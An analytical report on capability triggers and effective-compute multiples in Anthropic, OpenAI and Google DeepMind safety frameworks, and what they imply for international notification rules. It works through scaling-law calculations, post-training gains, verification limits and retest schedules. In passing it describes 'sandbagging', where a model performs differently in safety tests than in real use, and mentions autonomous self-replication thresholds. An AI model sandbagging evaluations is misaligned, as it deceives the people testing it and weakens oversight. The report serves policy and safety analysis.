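# Alert thresholds and effective-compute multiples in AI developers' safety frameworks, and what they suggest for international notification rules

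## What a capability trigger is and what three developers' frameworks now say

An AI developer's safety framework is a published policy that links what its models can do to the tests, safeguards and pauses the developer promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. All three use triggers, which are conditions that oblige someone to act when a model meets them. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing the model.

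Governments could also use capability triggers among themselves. An agreement might require a state to notify others when a developer on its territory achieves a dangerous or unexpected gain in AI capability, and its drafters would need to specify what condition starts that duty. The companies have several years of experience with such conditions, though they wrote them for their own use and mostly for purposes other than notification.

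### Models, tests and elicitation

The frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities, in reasoning and in acting on its own, come near or exceed those of other Google models, so the bar rises as Google's models improve. Google also counts all versions that stem mainly from one large training run as the same model. Because a model can gain abilities after that run, the framework needs a separate rule for retesting new versions. OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

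A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For biological weapons, testers cannot carry out the dangerous act itself, so they have to build stand-ins. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes some that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in which the model automated work on acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of questions on laboratory biology. Every trigger that relies on such tests also depends on someone's judgement of what a given score implies about real danger.

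Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations under the 2023 policy had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best, but it thought a large underestimate of ability was unlikely. A model may also cause an underestimate itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than under real conditions. OpenAI proposes to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's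 true ability.

### Absolute and relative triggers

An absolute trigger fires at a fixed level, as when a town closes its riverside road whenever the water reaches four metres. A relative trigger fires after a set change from a baseline or an expected trend, as when the town inspects the riverbanks each time the river has risen half a metre since the last inspection.

Most thresholds in the three frameworks are absolute. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry begins where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. This definition involves a comparison, but the level is still absolute because the baseline year is fixed. The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. A fixed amount of computing power can also be an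 absolute trigger. OpenAI leaves legal compute thresholds out of its Preparedness Framework but relies on them in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for Californian and European law.

Developers use relative triggers mostly to decide whether to reassess a model. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a rule that called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. It has since dropped the rule. Google's equivalent has no numerical threshold. A later version of a model needs a new assessment if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable.

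An absolute trigger requires someone to know where the danger begins and have a test for it. Anthropic now concedes that it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A list of fixed thresholds also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A relative trigger can catch a jump that nobody anticipated, provided the measure of progress picks it up. But it does not show whether the jump matters, because a weak model may improve fourfold and stay harmless, while a model just short of a dangerous level needs only a small improvement to reach it.

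Google compares each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small gains add up. If a developer compared each version only with its immediate predecessor, a long series of small gains would never reach the trigger.

A hybrid, such as Google's procedure, uses a relative trigger to decide when to test a model and an absolute one to interpret the results. Google normally gives a new frontier model a full assessment before its first external release. For later versions, staff first check signs of change that are easy to measure, such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. If the gain looks material, they run the tests for dangerous capabilities and compare the results with fixed levels of danger, which Google calls critical capability levels, and with alert thresholds slightly below them. This reserves the more demanding tests for versions that may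 need them. However, Google's staff decide what counts as "material", and an outsider could not tell from the framework whether a given improvement should have triggered a new assessment.

### What a trigger sets off

Once a model reaches a capability trigger, the developer may have to test it again, strengthen safeguards, pause development or release, or notify someone outside the company. The same ability can lead to different duties. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, as grounds for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, at which it would test further and speed up its preparations. It had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for those stronger safeguards.

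The most common consequence is stronger safeguards. These include security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment safeguards, which limit what users can get the model to do. METR compared twelve policies and found commitments on weight security in eleven and on deployment safeguards in all twelve.

Promises to pause are more conditional. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's promise is narrower. Its policy requires a delay for models at its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research only if Anthropic clearly leads every competitor, or if all competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy also leaves the company free to pause in other circumstances. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner,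 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the chief executive's stated reason was to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

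Notification gets the least attention, and METR's list of nine common elements has no separate entry for notifying a government. Google "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of any model it has publicly analysed. This analysis would inform the public, but it is not a formal notice to any government.

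Anyone drafting notification rules who borrows a trigger from these documents will usually be borrowing one meant for testing, protecting or pausing. A trigger for retesting can fire often, because a false alarm uses only some of the developer's staff time and computing power, but a false alarm sent to foreign governments could expose a secret or prompt a rival to speed up. Triggers for safeguards also fit badly, because they fire at the level where a model would be dangerous without protection, and the developer may then conclude that its protections suffice. If Google considers the risk mitigated, for example, its disclosure clause doesn't call for it to tell anyone. Other states might still want to know that the capability exists, since thieves could take the weights and another developer may soon reach the same level.

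Google may also consider whether rivals' public models already have the same ability with weaker safeguards. That is a sensible way to judge whether one more release adds risk, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a state should report a capability gain.

### The current documents

The table covers the versions in force in early December 2026.

| Framework | Main triggers | What they set off | Who decides |
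|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, v3.4 (July 2026) | A model reaches one of four capability thresholds, or is significantly more capable or risky than models already analysed in public | Planned safeguards; a published risk analysis; a delay in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
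| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, v3.1 (April 2026) | A material gain since the last full assessment; an alert threshold; a tracked or critical capability level | A new assessment; a response plan; safeguards and a review of the remaining risk | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, v2 (April 2025, under revision) | A model reaches High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: security controls, and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group; a Board committee oversees |

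These frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and its web page, updated on 2 December, still listed v3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives the version of its policy as v3.1.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing threshold and designated Astra the company's first Critical model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described a further framework in preparation, which would codify structured, evidence-based safety arguments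 for training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out OpenAI's current safeguards from research through to release. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to remain the latest numbered text. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its separate legal document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a trigger has fired work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic name them. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not say who is responsible for which decision, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic goes furthest towards outside scrutiny by requiring an external review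 when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to assess the risk. The reviewers publish comments, but the company makes the decision. An international rule that adopted one of these triggers unchanged would make a state's duty to notify depend on a private company's interpretation of its own tests.

Anthropic and Google both give reasons for wanting industry-wide rules. Anthropic used to promise protections that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote its framework to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It would prefer third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case and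 countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Critics can fairly answer that the rewrite also loosened Anthropic's own commitments. Google similarly argues that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

Frameworks of this kind are common among large Western developers but far from universal. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies that had published one and twenty that had committed, at or after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, to publishing one. None of the twelve is Chinese, which is a serious gap for any international rule based on these frameworks. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

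Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google. The finding most relevant to notification is that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can neither predict what a company will do nor establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

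## How effective compute is calculated and where the measure fails

A relative trigger needs a measure of how much a model has improved. Effective compute combines the amount of arithmetic used in training with improvements in method that produce a better model from the same amount of arithmetic. Anthropic defines it in the glossary of version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, as a metric based on scaling trends that "accounts for both FLOPs and algorithmic improvements". FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as individual additions and multiplications. According to a footnote, an effective-compute increase of K is an improvement in a pretrained model, on relevant tasks, equal to what the developer would have got by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K.

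The unit works like horsepower, which rates an engine by the number of horses that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual formula:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical training compute, the number of FLOPs in the training run, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. If a run uses twice the baseline's FLOPs and its methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times the baseline's.

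Anthropic used effective compute in a rule for pausing training as well as in its 4× rule for retesting. If a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, Anthropic promised to pause training on any other model with at least 1× the first model's effective compute. The company also said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and that it might replace the metric.

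### Turning a loss into a multiple

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average penalty for poor predictions, which developers measure on text they have kept out of the training data. A lower loss is better. As compute grows, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, and researchers describe that curve with a scaling law such as:

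L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute would get below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The number a sets the size of the gap above the floor, and b sets how quickly the gap shrinks as compute grows.

Anthropic's policy does not spell out a procedure. One that fits its definition goes as follows:

1. Train a reference family, meaning several models of different sizes that share one recipe, and measure their losses on the same held-out text.
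2. Fit L₀, a and b to the results.
3. Measure the new model's loss on that text.
4. Solve the formula for the compute that the reference recipe would have needed to reach this loss: C = (a / (L − L₀))^(1/b).
5. Divide by the same figure for the baseline model.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let C be compute as a multiple of the baseline model's, so the baseline has C = 1, and suppose the fitted values are L₀ = 1.9, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The baseline's loss is then 2.4, which is 0.5 above the floor L₀. The new model's loss is 2.335, which is 0.435 above it. The reference recipe would have needed (0.5 / 0.435)^10, or about 4.0, times the baseline's compute to reach the same loss. If the new run used 2.0 times the baseline's FLOPs, the remaining factor of 2.0 is algorithmic efficiency.

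These values are close to published ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and found an exponent b of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They cite an earlier study that found 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Because b is small, the formula raises the ratio of the two gaps to a power of about ten, which magnifies small errors.

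| Change to the invented example | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0× |
| New model's loss is 2.340 | 3.6× |
| New model's loss is 2.330 | 4.5× |
| b is 0.154 | 2.5× |
| b is 0.093 | 4.5× |
| L₀ is 1.8 (and a is 0.6, so that the baseline's loss stays at 2.4) | 3.1× |

A 0.2% shift in measured loss can therefore decide whether a model reaches a 4× trigger. With real data, the three fitted numbers would vary together, so some of these errors would partly cancel. A rule that uses a multiple would still have to specify the test text, the reference family and the fitted curve in advance, or a developer could change the result by refitting the curve.

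### Gains that pretraining loss leaves out

Loss suits pretraining well because all the models do the same task, and the developer can check progress at any point in the run without designing a new test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure for developers to share.

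But loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the pretraining losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
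| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four, yet it scores below o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If that is right, a multiple calculated from pretraining loss would have stayed near 1× throughout, and a 4× trigger would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years.

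Anthropic knew of the gap. It counted post-training improvements in calendar months because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

Loss can also improve faster than measured ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Two capability indexes show no such acceleration, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. A trigger based on loss alone could therefore fire before measured ability has risen to match.

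Reasoning at run time causes a related problem. A reasoning model works through a problem in a chain of tokens before it answers, and often does better with a longer chain. The same weights can therefore perform at several levels, depending on how much computing the user pays for, while the pretraining loss stays the same. Tools have a similar effect, since a model that can search the web or run code may solve problems it could not solve alone.

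In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. The gain is real for anyone who already has the teacher, but it does not allow a developer at the frontier to reach higher abilities with the same compute. The practical danger for a trigger is that an inspector who watches only for large training runs could miss a capable model distilled with little compute.

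Changes in data are harder to handle. Gundlach and colleagues point out that perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, depends on the dataset. A model trained on more code will tend to predict code better and may predict novels worse, so its multiple depends on which the test set contains. Each company also measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

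Developers also have a reason to manipulate a model's measured loss once it has consequences. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would score badly on ordinary text because it would treat every word with a Z as nearly impossible, but it might be as dangerous as any other model. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

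### Compute-equivalent gain

Post-training enhancements are improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, tools or better prompts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express the benefit of these enhancements in units of training compute too, as a "compute-equivalent gain". To calculate it, a researcher measures a model's score with and without the enhancement, estimates how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the higher score, and divides that estimate by the compute used to train the original model.

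One of their cases was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) whose developers had taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Many of the figures are lower bounds like this because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to rely on other researchers' published comparisons.

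| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompts to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
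| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering; over 67 on maths | About 10% | 1× |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on the benchmarks that suited them, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates date from 2023 and cover models now far behind the frontier. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but more in the general picture. They also warned that matching a fivefold increase in training compute on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall, because extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly.

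Newer figures are scarce. Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models' gains on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were equivalent to those from roughly 10 times more pretraining compute. Running such models costs much more. Anthropic assumed a gain of 3× a year from post-training as a whole, but called this an informal estimate and did not explain it. Epoch AI doubts that anyone can work out a reliable trend from public data, because developers publish so little about the compute they use after pretraining.

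Multiplying the gains from separate enhancements would also be a mistake. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to pretraining, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9×. Enhancements after training may overlap in the same way, or some may reinforce one another, as when a model that reasons better also uses its tools better.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

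Converting physical compute into effective compute requires a rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers outside the companies usually estimate this rate from the training compute, release date and measured ability of past models. They calculate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen.

The estimates differ widely. In Epoch AI's collection, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues puts the gain at 3× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5× to 64×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6× with its main method, and 10× or 20× with two others. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of about 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study.

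The measure is unreliable partly because data are scarce. The training compute of many models is secret, and benchmarks become too easy after a few years. Small samples can mislead badly. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would amount to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year. More careful statistical models can also be flawed, because they may assume that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate in the 2024 study as much as nine times slower.

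Similar estimates may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that appear to agree that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. Two of them are for the compute needed to train a model, and the third is for the compute needed to run one.

Estimates of growth in effective compute depend on which factors they include. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, spending and algorithms to get about 10× a year. Anthropic's policy multiplies 4.2× for physical compute, 2.8× for algorithms and an informal 3× for post-training to get 35×. Without the post-training factor, Anthropic's total would be about 12×, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the least well-supported number.

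All these rates use a single multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, whether the training run is large or small. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder target, which took more compute to reach. Most of the smaller innovations they tried, such as different activation functions, gave the same modest advantage at every size.

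They then extended the curves to about 10^22 FLOPs, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023 (though well below the largest), and added estimates from other studies. By this estimate, progress since the LSTM raised effective compute about 3,360× at that scale, but perhaps only 20× at 10^16 FLOPs. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation is long. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOPs, some five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which the 3,360× figure applies. Some earlier studies also found little difference between architectures in how steeply the loss falls.

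Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han test the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compare the advance in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the advance in training data from a 2019 collection of web pages to the much larger and more carefully filtered sets of 2025. The data contributed more. Epoch AI thinks that scale and data both matter, but isn't sure that either is enough to explain the measured gains.

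If efficiency does depend on scale, simply multiplying compute by efficiency no longer measures effective compute accurately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls that model misspecified and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms bring no further gain until the developer has enough compute to exploit them. A method that looks like a 2× improvement in a small experiment could then yield a much larger gain in a full-sized run, and a developer that forecast its next model from small experiments would set its safety margin too low.

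Measured effective compute also depends heavily on the choice of reference family. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer. A rule that specifies "4× effective compute" without naming the reference family is therefore incomplete, and a rule that lets each developer choose the family gives developers some control over the result.

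### Whether equal multiples bring equal danger

A fixed multiple is a good trigger only if each fourfold gain adds roughly the same amount of dangerous ability, but many test scores follow an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Suppose, for illustration, that each fourfold increase multiplies the odds of success at some harmful task by 2.7. One increase would take a weak model from a 2% success rate to 5%, and a stronger model from 27% to 50%. Anthropic partly allowed for this difference by letting its Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a model was only just below a threshold.

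Different abilities also improve at different rates. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could expect on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four benchmarks the limits held well, and the predicted share of later models scoring below them was off by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, however, the limit kept rising as methods improved, so the same pretraining compute produced steadily better scores.

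That result partly supports both sides. Pretraining compute predicts a good deal about what a model can do, so it is useful as a warning sign. But the exception is serious, because developers have concentrated much of their recent reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and skill at code is close to skill at cyberattacks. The benchmarks also measured ordinary abilities, so it is a matter of conjecture whether a model's ability to help with a biological weapon follows compute as regularly as a multiple-choice score does.

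Broad measures of ability can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a recent acceleration, which it attributes to reasoning models, in three of the four measures it examined. Whether a relative trigger fired could therefore have depended on which of the four its drafters had picked.

Anthropic planned to track the dangers more directly by measuring loss on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This is better than an average over the whole internet, but a weighted average can still mask a jump in one field when the others progress slowly, and the mix has to include the right field. A drafter could reduce the problem by setting a separate multiple for each field, though this would require more tests and produce more false alarms.

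### What an outsider can check

An agreement between states also needs a measure that others can verify. Physical compute is the easier part of effective compute to verify, because an inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the total. As a hypothetical example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. If the inspector knew only that the chips had run at between 30% and 50% of full speed, the estimate would range from 4.7 to 7.8 × 10^25. The inspector could roughly check the estimate against the data centre's electricity use.

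Even these signs can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues note that some advances, such as Flash Attention, cut the time and energy of a run without changing the number of FLOPs. An inspector who relied on a power meter would therefore underestimate how much training had taken place. The same chips may also serve customers, run experiments and train several models at once, and only the developer's records show how it divided their use.

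Outsiders can see almost nothing of a developer's algorithmic efficiency. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that firms can keep new methods and data to themselves, and only the developer knows the loss, the test text, the reference curve and the amount of reinforcement learning that followed. An industry-wide average is too uncertain for an inspector to use instead. If a developer repeated last year's training run with the same number of FLOPs, a year of better methods would raise its effective compute by anything from 2× to 50×, based on Epoch AI's range. Two governments with the same accurate data on chips could therefore disagree about whether the developer had reached a 4× trigger.

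Direct access would narrow the range. An inspector could keep a secret set of test texts and run it on both the new model and an agreed reference family, so the developer could not choose a favourable test or train on the answers. The developer would have to hand over its base model as it stood before reinforcement learning, or let the inspector test it on the developer's own machines. Either arrangement would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the test would still miss every gain made after pretraining.

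## Choosing when to test a model again

A developer that can measure progress still has to decide how much of it should trigger new tests. Testing too rarely could let a model pass a dangerous level before anyone checks, while testing too often may leave staff no time to improve the tests. In 2023 and 2024 all three developers set this threshold as a multiple of effective compute, and two added a time limit. By 2026 all three had dropped their multiples.

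### The first retest rules

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It wanted to avoid training a dangerous model by accident. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes, and serious tests are slow because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first, so a developer could overshoot a threshold. Regular tests limit the overshoot. Anthropic also aimed for a 6× safety margin, wider than the 4× interval, so that training could continue during testing.

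The three-month limit was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's definition of effective compute at the time mentioned fine-tuning techniques, but the company proposed to track it through signs such as loss on a test set, which would miss most of those improvements.

Tests in the middle of a training run are hard to interpret because a half-trained model has not yet had all the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so its score may understate them. Anthropic promised to do some of this fine-tuning before testing such models, and thought it might do all of it once models became more dangerous. It also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test each time effective compute doubled.

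OpenAI (2023) started with the smaller multiple. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a "beta" from December 2023, it promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute rose more than 2× or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI set no maximum time between tests, although its Preparedness team had to send the company's leaders and Board a monthly report on risks.

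The breakthrough clause could have made up for a weakness in the multiple. Staff could reasonably have called the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models a breakthrough, even though it barely changed pretraining loss. But the clause works only if someone recognises the breakthrough early, and researchers may not know how important a method is until they have tested a model that uses it.

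Google DeepMind (2024) chose the largest multiple and made the weakest commitment. In May 2024 it was "aiming to" evaluate its models after every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called the framework exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025.

### Late tests and hurried tests

Anthropic is the only one of the three known to have published a review of how well it kept to its schedule. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reported finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation and had produced better tests.

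The three-day delay did little harm, but the quality of the tests was a more serious problem. The 2023 policy called for elicitation close to the best that Anthropic knew how to do, yet some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. An employee who had worked on the policy later conceded in an online discussion that the tests had significantly underestimated the models' capabilities, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. If that is right, the wide margin below the thresholds made up for the weak tests, and that margin shrinks with every new generation of models.

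Anthropic blamed its three-month testing cycle, which it found had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods. Its new policy doubled the limit to six months. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a team that must finish a round every quarter has little time to design the next one. But the schedule can explain only part of the lapse, because asking a model to reason step by step takes very little time. Anthropic was also assessing its own conduct, and the remedy it chose made the rule easier to keep.

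The old rule was also unclear about what had to happen every three months. If each round had to finish within three months of the last, staff had to guess how long the tests would take and start early enough. The new rule defined when a full round became necessary.

### Anthropic's two-stage procedure

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic used a quick check to decide whether a model needed the full set of tests. The procedure had four steps:

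1. Staff make a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model. They compare it with the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment.
2. The model counts as "notably more capable" if it shows a rise of 4× or more in effective compute on automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. It also counts if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements have accumulated.
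3. If neither condition holds, staff need do no more, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decides that a full assessment is warranted anyway.
4. If either condition holds, staff carry out a comprehensive assessment. Ideally they finish it, and the company's leaders reach a decision, within about a month.

Suppose Anthropic comprehensively assesses a model in January, and later versions reach 1.8× the January model's effective compute in March and 3× in May. Neither version needs a new comprehensive assessment. By July, six months have passed, so the current version needs one even if it has reached only 3.5×.

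A comprehensive assessment took much more work than the preliminary check. Staff had to map the most likely ways to misuse the model and argue that they had left out no substantial danger. They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and check that low scores reflected the model's limits rather than a flaw in the test. They had to test versions without safety training, since attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, and give the model the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

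The second condition uses elapsed time in place of a metric for improvements after pretraining, which Anthropic lacked. Time is a crude substitute because these improvements don't arrive evenly. At the 3× a year that Anthropic informally assumed, six months of them would amount to about 1.7×. A new method, such as training models to reason, could bring more than that in one release, but the time condition would not require a new assessment until the six months had passed. Still, because of this condition, a large gain that never showed up in effective compute would eventually have led to a comprehensive assessment.

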